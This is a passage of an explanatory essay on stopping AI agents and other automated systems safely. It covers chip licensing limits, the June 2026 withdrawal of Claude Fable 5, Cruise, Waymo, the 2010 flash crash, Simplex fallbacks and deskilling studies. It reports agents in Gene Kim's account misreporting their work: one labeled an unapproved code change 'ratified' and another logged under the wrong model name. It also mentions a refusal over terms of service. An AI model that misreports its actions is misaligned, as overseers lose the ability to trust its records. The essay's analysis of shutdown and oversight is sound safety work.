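2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip until a new license arrives.

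The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old license. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of a current high-end chip. Petrie's main concern is stolen or diverted chips. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip at an unknown location without internet, but such a chip would also receive no new licenses and would stop by itself.

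This comes close to the condition that nothing should have to work correctly. The blocks still have to count and check signatures properly, so Petrie uses many of them. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip that the blocks control.

A license differs from a weak link in what causes the stop. A weak link fails because of the same heat that makes the weapon dangerous. A license runs out after a set time or a set amount of work by the chip, whether or not anything is wrong. If renewal is automatic, a dangerous agent keeps running until someone notices the danger and withholds the next renewal. If each renewal needs a person's approval, the agent also stops if that person is ill or asleep when the license runs out.

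A stopped chip stays stopped even if someone switches it off and on again, because its allowance starts at zero. Unlike a melted capacitor, a chip without a license can return to work, so a mistaken stop does much less harm. But anyone who steals the signing keys can keep every chip running, and destroying all copies of the keys would disable the chips permanently. Stopping one set of chips also doesn't stop a copy of the agent that runs on others.

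Whether staying stopped is harmless depends, as before, on the agent's work. The timing of the halt makes matters worse, because in Petrie's design the allowance falls only when the chip computes, so it can run out only in the middle of a calculation. If that calculation belongs to the billing agent, the business is left with the same locked records and double payments as after any other halt.

An expiring permission most clearly fails the condition that stopping should be right in every accident, because a broken network connection stops the agent just as a deliberate refusal to renew does. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication or even deliver new licenses on physical storage devices. But with a longer license, the agent can also keep running for longer after a refusal to renew.

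Suppose a permission lasts V hours from its latest renewal, and the operator renews it every R hours. After the operator decides to stop the agent, it may run for up to V more hours. After the network fails, it runs for at least V − R more hours. With a three-day permission renewed daily, the agent keeps running through any outage of less than two days, but a dangerous agent may take three days to stop. A ten-minute permission renewed every minute stops the agent within ten minutes, but so may an outage of little more than nine minutes. Three days may be soon enough to make stolen chips useless, but it is far too slow for an agent sending wrong payments. A storm that damages power lines may also cut the connection that the grid's agent needs to renew its permission.

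Designers can make the lapse less disruptive because they know in advance when a permission will expire. The program around the billing agent could refuse to start a half-hour batch if the permission has only twenty minutes left. The right to begin new work could also expire before the right to finish or reverse work in progress, much as an industrial robot's controlled stop keeps the power on until the arm is at rest. Giving the right to finish or reverse work to separate, simpler software would be safer than leaving it with an agent that may be misbehaving.

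Locks can expire in the same way. If each lock lasted five minutes unless the agent renewed it, the fifty customer records would be free again within five minutes of the agent halting. But a database that has voted yes in a two-phase commit can't let its locks expire, because someone might spend the customer's $40 before the decision to commit or abort arrives.

These measures suit work that comes in batches. An agent that balances a power grid works continuously, so its permission can expire safely only if a person or another system takes over at the same moment.

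## What happened when deployed systems were stopped

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two AI models it had released three days earlier, while its customers' agents were still using them. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The US government had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Officials were worried about what people might do with the models, not about agents refusing to stop, so the case has little bearing on the shutdown problem. It can still show how a halt affects the people and software that relied on an agent.

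### How Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government had phoned at 1 p.m. and given Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when access ended. A script sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. It got a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error a minute later, with advice to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

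Anthropic thus took more than four and a half hours to carry out the order, but Willison lost access to the model between one request and the next. People who saw the company's announcement that evening had a little warning, but an agent running unattended had no chance to finish or reverse its current step.

The order applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. All its other models kept running.

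Anthropic stopped the model, the first of the six places where someone can halt an agent. The programs that carried out the agents' work kept running on other companies' computers. Their behavior after that depended on how each company had built them.

GitHub (2026) removed Fable from every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, and left the other Claude models available. Software at GitLab, another platform for developers, kept sending requests to Fable after the model stopped responding. According to GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026), anyone who chose Fable in its agent chat got an error, and error rates stayed high until engineers removed Fable from the list of models. Users had to select another model by hand.

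The coding tool Cursor switched models without telling its users. One user, Paul_Harker, described this in a forum post, *I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead*. The menu still showed Fable, but the requests went to Composer 2.5. When the user asked the agent why it wasn't Fable, it attributed the switch to a file with "Fable" in its name. Cursor's staff replied that the file was unrelated and acknowledged that the tool displayed no message about the change.

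GitLab's error was more disruptive than Cursor's substitution, but it was safer for any agent that can change things, because it stopped the work and left a person to decide whether another model was fit to continue. Cursor kept the work going under a model that nobody had chosen for it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their validation procedures, promises to customers and industry rules before rerouting work to another model, and suggested recording which substitute they used.

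### A night with the wrong model

Gene Kim, who writes books about keeping large computer systems running, has given the most detailed account of interrupted agents. In July 2026 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly retold a talk in which Kim described losing Fable mid-session.

Kim had built a searchable archive of what he had read, watched and discussed, including 25,923 screenshots and 590 recorded meetings. It ran on about 50,000 lines of code, and several long-running agents maintained it. One handled messages and the calendar, and another managed the code and the long jobs on a rented server.

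He already knew that an older model might not cope. Fable had once refused a task because of a question about YouTube's terms of service and handed the session to Opus, which could not operate the tools Fable had built. Part of the trouble was an out-of-date help message in the main tool. Opus ran the tool, read that a command didn't exist, and stopped. Fable read the same message, noticed evidence that the command existed, checked the source code and ran the command. O'Reilly points out that developers report the same habit of getting around obstacles when they test frontier models. The habit made Fable useful to Kim, but it also let the archive become dependent on Fable without anyone noticing.

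The day before the halt, Kim heard that Fable would become unavailable in ten days. He planned a rehearsal in which Fable would write full documentation and a new Opus session would then try to run the system from that alone. He was about a day into this plan when Fable became unavailable.

The two agents that made the important decisions switched to Opus 4.8 mid-conversation. Kim treated the situation as an emergency and began turning off everything that might act by itself. He canceled five timers on one agent, seven on another and a table of scheduled jobs. One scheduled job ran anyway at three in the morning. With Opus set to its highest thinking level, a keystroke sometimes took six minutes to go through.

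Few of the faults were obvious, and the status dashboard stayed green throughout. Kim described this as "a normal state quietly going wrong". One agent signed its log entries as Fable all day while it was running on Opus. An agent added a change to the main copy of the code and labeled it "ratified", although nobody had ratified it.

Kim stabilized the system again within a few hours. He found that Fable had written most of the missing documentation but had never saved it with the rest of the code. The drafts were about 80 percent finished, and two new Opus sessions used them to bring the archive under control. The recovery relied partly on luck, because Kim had not known the drafts existed.

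His story is a single case, told in an entertaining talk, and the system at risk was a personal archive. The same faults would be more serious in the billing job from the previous section. A substitute model would take over the job after 6,200 customers had already been moved and while one was paying twice, and it might have to rely on a log with the wrong model name.

### What took over, and how Fable came back

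Other users' automated work also froze partway through, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Some users barely noticed the interruption. In *When Fable got pulled, only 10% of my stack noticed*, a post in an online community, one user describes keeping Fable for difficult diagnosis and planning while other models did the remaining 90 percent of the work. Kim later tried a competing coding agent from OpenAI and found that his prompts carried over with almost no effort.

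Anthropic restored access in stages. Some US organizations got Mythos back after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, more than eighteen days after the halt. Perez praises this staged return, which depended on evidence that the problem was under control, and observes that existing rules on stopping AI contain almost nothing about restarting it.

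Fable had changed by the time it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. If an agent resumed an old job on 1 July, a different model was therefore more likely than before to handle some of its steps. A business that had tested the agent in early June would have had good reason to test it again.

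People disagree about whether the halt improved safety. The report that alarmed the government described software flaws that Fable had identified, and Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. David Sacks, a co-chair of the White House's council of science advisers, defended the order, arguing that if Fable's safeguards failed, people would have access to Mythos's hacking abilities. The government could act before anyone had settled the question because the halt did fairly little damage. If hospitals and banks had relied on Fable for years, a mistaken halt would have done far more damage, and officials would have needed better evidence to justify the risk.

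### Why the Fable case is weak evidence about losing AI altogether

Businesses had been using Fable for only three days, so few could have dismissed the staff or dismantled the software that did the work before. Anthropic's older models also stayed available, and the error message Willison got once Fable was gone named one of them as a replacement. Kim used Opus to repair the damage from losing Fable. If every Anthropic model had gone down at once, he would have had to set up another company's model that night or do the repairs himself.

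The available accounts also come mostly from software developers, who tend to post about their problems publicly and can often wait a day for a fix. Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, wrote that UK hospitals had been piloting the model. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes his remark but does not confirm it. Even if he is right, a hospital three days into a pilot would probably still have had its usual staff and methods.

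Kim's experience is a reason not to give the model's newness too much weight, because a business can come to depend on a model before its managers consider it essential. He had built most of the archive over two months, and Fable had been public for only three days, yet Opus could no longer run the archive without help.

### Cruise and the danger of pulling over

If something goes wrong, a driverless car should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by coming to rest somewhere safe. Stopping where it is may block traffic, so the car may need to keep driving until it can pull over.

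On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath (Fortune, 2024). It dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters) and caused severe injuries.

The Cruise car was following a safety procedure. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recall notice, Cruise's software was meant to minimize "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision, in many cases by pulling out of traffic and in others by staying where it was. The car had already stopped, which was the right response, but the procedure then made it move again.

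Whether a self-driving car should stay in its lane or pull over after a crash is a difficult choice, and one that a warhead's designers never face. Suppose that staying in the lane does 1 unit of expected harm, by blocking the road and risking another crash, while moving with a person under the car does 1,000. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is less than 1 in 1,000. A car that can reliably rule this out should usually pull over. But if its software misclassifies a frontal collision as a side impact, it may treat the chance as close to zero when someone is there.

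Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars on 7 November. Cruise (2023) reported that all of them had the defect, so every car in the fleet might have made the same mistake in a similar crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles took those cars off the road in a second, much slower stop. It suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the company paused its driverless rides in every other market too. Passengers could still use taxis, buses and their own cars.

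Poor information may have contributed to the delay. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with another California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives planned to show a video of the whole accident and "let the video speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The department maintained that it first learned of the dragging from another agency. But the federal highway safety agency received the full video within hours of its own meeting on 3 October, and the department met Cruise again on 11, 13 and 16 October before it suspended the permit.

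One collision isn't enough to tell whether Cruise's cars should have pulled over less often, because there is no record of the crashes that pulling over prevented. A rule that a car must never move after a collision would have protected this pedestrian, but it might have harmed people in other accidents.

### Waymo's stalled cars and its freeway rides

On 20 December 2025 a large power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals across much of the city. Driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped in the streets, some at intersections, and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

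Each car was acting reasonably. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed thousands of such signals that day. When unsure, however, a car might ask a staff member to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut caused so many of these requests at once that some cars had to wait for an answer.

Waiting for a person is a good fallback when one car has a problem, but it can fail when the same event affects a whole fleet. In a hypothetical fleet where one employee can answer 60 requests an hour, few cars wait long if 20 requests arrive each hour. If 180 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 120 an hour, and most of the cars in it are standing in the road.

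People on foot, on bicycles and in ordinary cars could still get around the stalled taxis, and drivers could treat the dead signals as stop signs. The incident is therefore a limited guide to a city where most vehicles are driverless. There, stalled cars might fill the streets that tow trucks and ambulances need.

A later halt stopped only part of the service. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, as Fortune reported that month. This is graceful degradation, since the company gave up one function and kept the rest. It is hard for a car to stop safely on a freeway, because the traffic is fast and there may be nowhere to pull over. On a city street, a stopped car is usually more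 of a nuisance than a danger. Passengers who wanted a freeway trip could take a slower route or find a human driver.

Waymo could make this distinction because its cars can tell a freeway from a city street before they enter it. An AI agent with a single set of permissions for everything has no such boundary. Its operator would have to separate tasks in advance, such as reading customer records and sending payments, to be able to stop one without the other.

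### Automated pauses in the crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have a longer history of automatic stops. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Many of the trading programs involved, which were far simpler than today's AI agents, shut themselves off at about the same time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate shares and futures, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

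At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor's program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 900, or 1,800 if volume doubled.

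High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Almost no one wanted to keep what they bought. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

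Many firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too sharply. This was prudent for each firm, because a sudden fall might mean that its data were wrong or that it was about to lose more than it could afford. But these firms also supplied much of the market's liquidity, the standing offers that let others buy and sell at reasonable prices. When they paused together, those offers disappeared while sell orders kept arriving.

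Some sell orders were then matched with the only bids left, placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Shares in some large companies traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' values a few minutes earlier. Exchanges later canceled these trades, a large-scale compensating action that was possible because they had complete records and the authority to undo the trades.

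A different kind of pause helped the futures market. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased and more buyers had appeared. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because the pause did not apply to them.

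When a single firm pauses, other firms' orders keep executing without its bids, whereas a pause by the exchange stops all trading, so nobody can sell into an empty market and buyers have a moment to return. If 20 firms each supply 5 percent of the bids, a fault at one firm removes 5 percent of them. If all 20 pause at the same drop in price, the market loses all its bids, even though every safeguard has worked as designed.

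Businesses that use AI agents could create the same problem. If many of them rely on one model and set similar rules for halting it, a single alarming event might stop all their agents within minutes, including agents that supply something other businesses need.

A single five-second pause in one market is weak evidence that pauses help in general. Low prices might have drawn buyers back even without the pause, and the causes of the crash are still in dispute. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures contract on the day of the crash. A market can also close without much harm, as it does every night, but a grid operator can't suspend the demand for electricity.

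### What made stopping tolerable

People coped with these stops for reasons that had little to do with the design of the halted systems. Fable was new, and older models could replace it, if imperfectly. Waymo's freeway suspension left its city service running, and Cruise's former passengers had other ways to travel. The futures market closed for only five seconds. More serious harm came when a system had to act again after stopping, as Cruise's car did, or when many systems stopped together and took away something that others relied on. None of these stops completely and lastingly removed a service that people had depended on for years and could not replace. The grid agent's customers would face such a loss if its operators halted it with no person or other system ready to take over.

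## Whether people or simpler systems can take over

When stopping a service doesn't make it safe, operators have to hand the work to a fallback, such as a person, an older model or a simpler program. The harm from halting the grid agent depends on how soon the fallback can start, how much of the work it can do and how long it can keep going.

Most safeguards for AI agents only detect a dangerous action and block it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusing to act is not always safe.

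### A staged fallback for a power grid

Grid dispatch means deciding how much each power station generates, so that supply matches demand. Suppose a grid company has given this job to an AI agent. The company's plan for graceful degradation might have five stages.

| Stage | Who or what runs the grid | What the company or its customers lose | What the stage depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full agent | The agent forecasts demand, buys reserves and sends instructions every few minutes | Nothing | The agent, its provider and the network |
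| 2. Fewer permissions | The agent proposes instructions and an operator approves them | Speed and some savings | The same, plus enough operators to check the proposals |
| 3. Older model | A model the company has already tested on this job makes the proposals | Forecasting accuracy | A provider that is still running |
| 4. Simple controller | A conventional program follows fixed rules, raising output when the grid's frequency drops | Efficient scheduling | Sensors, links to the power stations and generators on standby |
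| 5. Manual operation | Operators phone the power stations and work from a printed schedule | Power for some customers, in rotation | Trained staff and phones with their own power supply |

The last stage needs a defined minimum, because no one can test a claim like "manual control is available." The company could instead commit to supplying every hospital and water pump, and 60 percent of other demand, for three days with four operators on each shift. An inspector could then ask the company to demonstrate this on a Sunday when demand is low.

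Operators shouldn't always go down the stages in order. If they suspect the agent of misleading them, the second stage is a poor choice, because they would be approving proposals from the system they distrust. The older model may take an hour to set up, which is too long for a grid. In an emergency, the company would do better to switch straight to the simple controller, which reacts within seconds, and move back up to the older model once staff understand what went wrong.

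Car safety engineers similarly define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them, and trigger a fallback. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, large computing centers, and communication networks. In all four fields, it finds little use of formal verification or live monitoring and too little human oversight. It recommends graded certification like aviation's.

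After Anthropic withdrew Fable in June 2026, Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) advised managers to choose a fallback for each job according to its risk, rather than accept whatever substitute the provider supplies. It recommends pausing work that can't tolerate a weaker model and says some processes may have to "fail back" to people. A grid company can't pause its work, so its last fallback has to be people who can do the job.

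### The Simplex architecture

The fourth stage has a well-developed theory. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system, and a simple, trusted controller takes over before the situation becomes unrecoverable. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity".

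Sha's first example is sorting a list. A fast, unverified program does the sorting, with a slow program that engineers have proved correct as a backup. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then confirms that the list is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

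Controlling a machine is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore uses an easier test. It rejects any command that might put the machine in a state from which the simple controller could not recover, and lets the others through. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

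The range of recoverable states can be surprising, as an invented example for the grid shows. A power station fails and leaves the grid 300 megawatts short. Batteries cover the whole gap at once. The simple controller then raises the output of standby generators by 20 megawatts a minute, which closes the gap in 15 minutes. For a shortfall S, a rate of increase r and a delay d before the controller starts, the batteries have to supply

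E = S²/(2r) + S·d.

With no delay, the batteries must hold 37.5 megawatt-hours for the grid to survive the loss of that station. A two-minute delay adds 10, for a total of 47.5. If the agent has been selling stored energy at a good price and only 40 megawatt-hours remain, the grid can no longer survive that loss, even though no one has lost power yet. A Simplex monitor would have had to refuse the sale that took the batteries below 47.5. If the fallback is a person who needs ten minutes to take over, the limit rises to 87.5.

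Engineers must calculate this boundary for every backup. Doing so in advance means assuming bad conditions, so the backup will often step in when it isn't needed. Calculating it live from current conditions is more precise but requires more computation from small onboard computers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two methods by measuring in advance how each backup recovers, then using the results to calculate the boundary live. In three test runs with sideways drift limited to one meter, the backup stepped in once per run on average, for about a second at most.

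*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. It also recommends against letting those models control the machine directly.

Simplex depends on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller all working, so unlike a weak link, it does not provide a safe default. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for.

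### Why office work rarely has a known boundary

Pandya and colleagues extend this idea to agents built on language models. They start with a margin ℓ, which measures how far the world is from a stated failure and turns negative when the failure happens. The safety value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over courses of action [ min over time ℓ ].

V is the agent's smallest margin from failure along the best course of action still open to it. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable, so a fallback has to take over before V becomes negative.

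One of their examples is a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above a month's living costs. Suppose those costs are $2,000, the balance is $2,600, and no income is due. If the assistant has already agreed to a nonrefundable $900 purchase that the shop will charge tomorrow, the balance will fall to $1,700. V is therefore −$300, even though the current margin is $600, and no fallback can prevent the failure.

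In simulated driving and shopping, the trained safeguards avoided disasters more reliably than safeguards that only block actions. But they are learned approximations and lack the proof that Sha wants for a simple controller. They also work only for failures that software can measure, such as a collision or a low bank balance.

Many possible errors in the earlier billing job have no such measure. A program can add up money collected in error, but it can't easily score a misleading email or a wrong price that looks plausible. The boundary also depends on how other people react. A customer may forgive a double charge or have already missed a rent payment because of it.

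*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws a similar contrast for agents that manage cloud computing. Safety controllers usually keep a continuous process within formal limits, whereas an agent changes a cloud system in a single step, which may be a valid command but the wrong thing to do. The command to delete a database looks the same whether the database is obsolete or holds this month's orders. The paper proposes reviewing each change before it takes effect, but the review can only make it likely that the change is right. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting Simplex-style methods to such agents as an open question.

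Partial limits are still useful. Sha describes a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the pump correctly, so it has to be safe whatever the patient presses, and it can do this by limiting the dose. Similarly, a business can have its payment software block more than $5,000 of refunds a day, whatever the agent requests. This cap limits losses from refunds but doesn't prevent the agent from making false promises. For work that nobody can limit in this way, the trusted fallback is usually a person.

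### How quickly people can take over

Experiments with automated cars measure the first few seconds of a takeover. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds when reading beforehand, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds. At that speed, a car travels nearly 190 meters in six seconds.

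For a person taking over from an automated system, operating the controls is easier than working out what is happening. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, even those who seldom practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding on the next navigation step and noticing failed instruments. A grid operator who takes over from an agent might similarly know how to start a generator but not which reserves the agent had already sold.

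### Whether people keep their skills

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills by using AI comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*), Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 Polish specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI tool that highlights adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, but it was available only on some days (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). In the three months before the tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of procedures without AI, a relative drop of about a fifth.

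The researchers compared 1,443 procedures but did not assign them at random, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms. The earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

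A Norwegian trial is more relevant to what happens after a halt, because it took AI away from doctors who had been using it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after they used AI, and measures how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

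| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo that researchers still need to confirm the Polish finding. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have become less attentive only while they were switching between days with and without AI, and that the effect could fade once the tool is removed.

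The Norwegian result is reassuring but limited. The tool did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase, and the experience they gained during the study could have hidden a loss of skill.

Studies of programmers have focused more on whether AI hinders learning than on whether it erodes existing skills. Anthropic had 52 software engineers complete a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then gave them a quiz. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone taking over from a coding agent would need most.

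Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, removed AI help without warning, much as a halt would. In their second experiment, 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5. On three final problems without AI, the group that had used GPT-5 solved 71 percent and the other group solved 77 percent. Most of the gap came from people who had asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this last difference may reflect existing differences between them.

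The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned no more for right answers, so it is weak evidence of how a dispatcher would perform during a blackout. Other trials had contrary results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without assistance.

Italy actually halted an AI system when it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, though that system was much weaker than today's agents. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a study of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. During the ban, experienced developers' overall productivity did not change, although simple tasks such as debugging took slightly longer. Less experienced developers produced more and better work. But the ban was short, and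 some developers may have got around it or never used ChatGPT.

By early 2026, some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, paid 57 experienced programmers to do tasks from their own projects and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers surveyed said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. These programmers could still work without AI, but a company that had planned its deadlines around the faster time would miss them if its AI were halted.

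Longer reliance may do more damage. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for over a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, which suggests that the length of reliance matters more than the kind of software.

None of these studies measures whether enough people remain to take over. Suppose 30 patients arrive at a hospital each hour, and it has eight triage nurses who can each assess five patients an hour. An agent then takes over most of the work, and the hospital keeps only two of the nurses. If it halts the agent, those two can assess 10 patients an hour, so the queue grows by 20 an hour even if they are as skilled as ever. Refresher training would not shorten the queue. The hospital would need to be able to call in four more nurses quickly to keep up with arrivals.

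### Backups that fail for the same reason

A backup helps only if it still works when the main system doesn't. Suppose an agent and the older model that replaces it are each unavailable one hour in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are down one hour in a million. But if 5 percent of the agent's failures have a cause that also disables the older model, both are down about one hour in 20,000, or about 50 times as often.

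An older model from the same provider can become unavailable for many of the same reasons as the newer one. Both may run in the same data centers and use the same login system, and one unpaid bill or government order could end access to both. In June 2026, Anthropic's older models stayed available only because the government order named two models rather than the company. A rival's model is a better backup, unless both companies rent servers from the same cloud provider.

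Two models from different companies can also make the same mistake. If hidden instructions in a supplier's invoice cause the agent to pay the wrong account, the replacement will read the same invoice and may do the same. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes more generally that extra copies of a system don't protect against faults in its design, and that engineers can reduce shared failures by using different algorithms or sensors. The grid's simple controller reads only numbers from its instruments, so hidden text can't affect it, although a faulty instrument could give both it and the agent wrong readings.

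Human fallbacks can also fail from the same cause as the agent. A storm that cuts the agent's connection may close the roads that the extra dispatchers would take to work. Many businesses may also need the same backup at once. If an AI provider that handles 50 percent of a market fails, and its rivals together have spare capacity for another 10 percent of the market, they can't take on four-fifths of its customers' work, even if every customer has a contract with a rival.

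### How deeply businesses depend on AI

The evidence that businesses are adopting AI widely is stronger than the evidence that they could no longer do without it. METR cites an estimate that one coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4 percent of the code changes saved on GitHub in early 2026. Al-Refai and colleagues describe agents for power grids and similar systems as "increasingly proposed", and much of the work they review uses simulators and test sites.

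In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on Chinese AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, are adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. The chairs call their use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

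The chairs wanted to discourage adoption, which gave them a reason to stress how hard removal would be. Their warning also concerns a planned replacement across many companies, and a company that needs years to replace a model everywhere might still be able to switch it off for an afternoon. But years would be too long if a hidden flaw in a widely used model meant that companies urgently had to stop using it altogether.

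A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers keeps it even if the maker goes out of business or a government orders the maker to withdraw it, so it is a useful backup for a model that runs only on its provider's servers. The House chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban may be justified on security grounds, but it would leave the operators of such infrastructure with fewer independent backups unless the United States builds up its own open models, as the chairs also urge.

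### When an operator should halt

An operator rarely knows whether an agent is dangerous. Let p be the chance that it will do harm H if it keeps running, and let C be the cost of halting it. If halting would prevent the harm, the operator should halt when

p × H > C.

The operator should therefore halt the agent once p exceeds C/H. With H = 1,000 and C = 1, that threshold is 0.1 percent. If C rises to 100, the threshold rises to 10 percent, even though the agent is just as dangerous as before.

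C is near zero for a weapon in storage, so its designers can use a weak link that makes it inert in any fire that is hot enough, without anyone estimating p.

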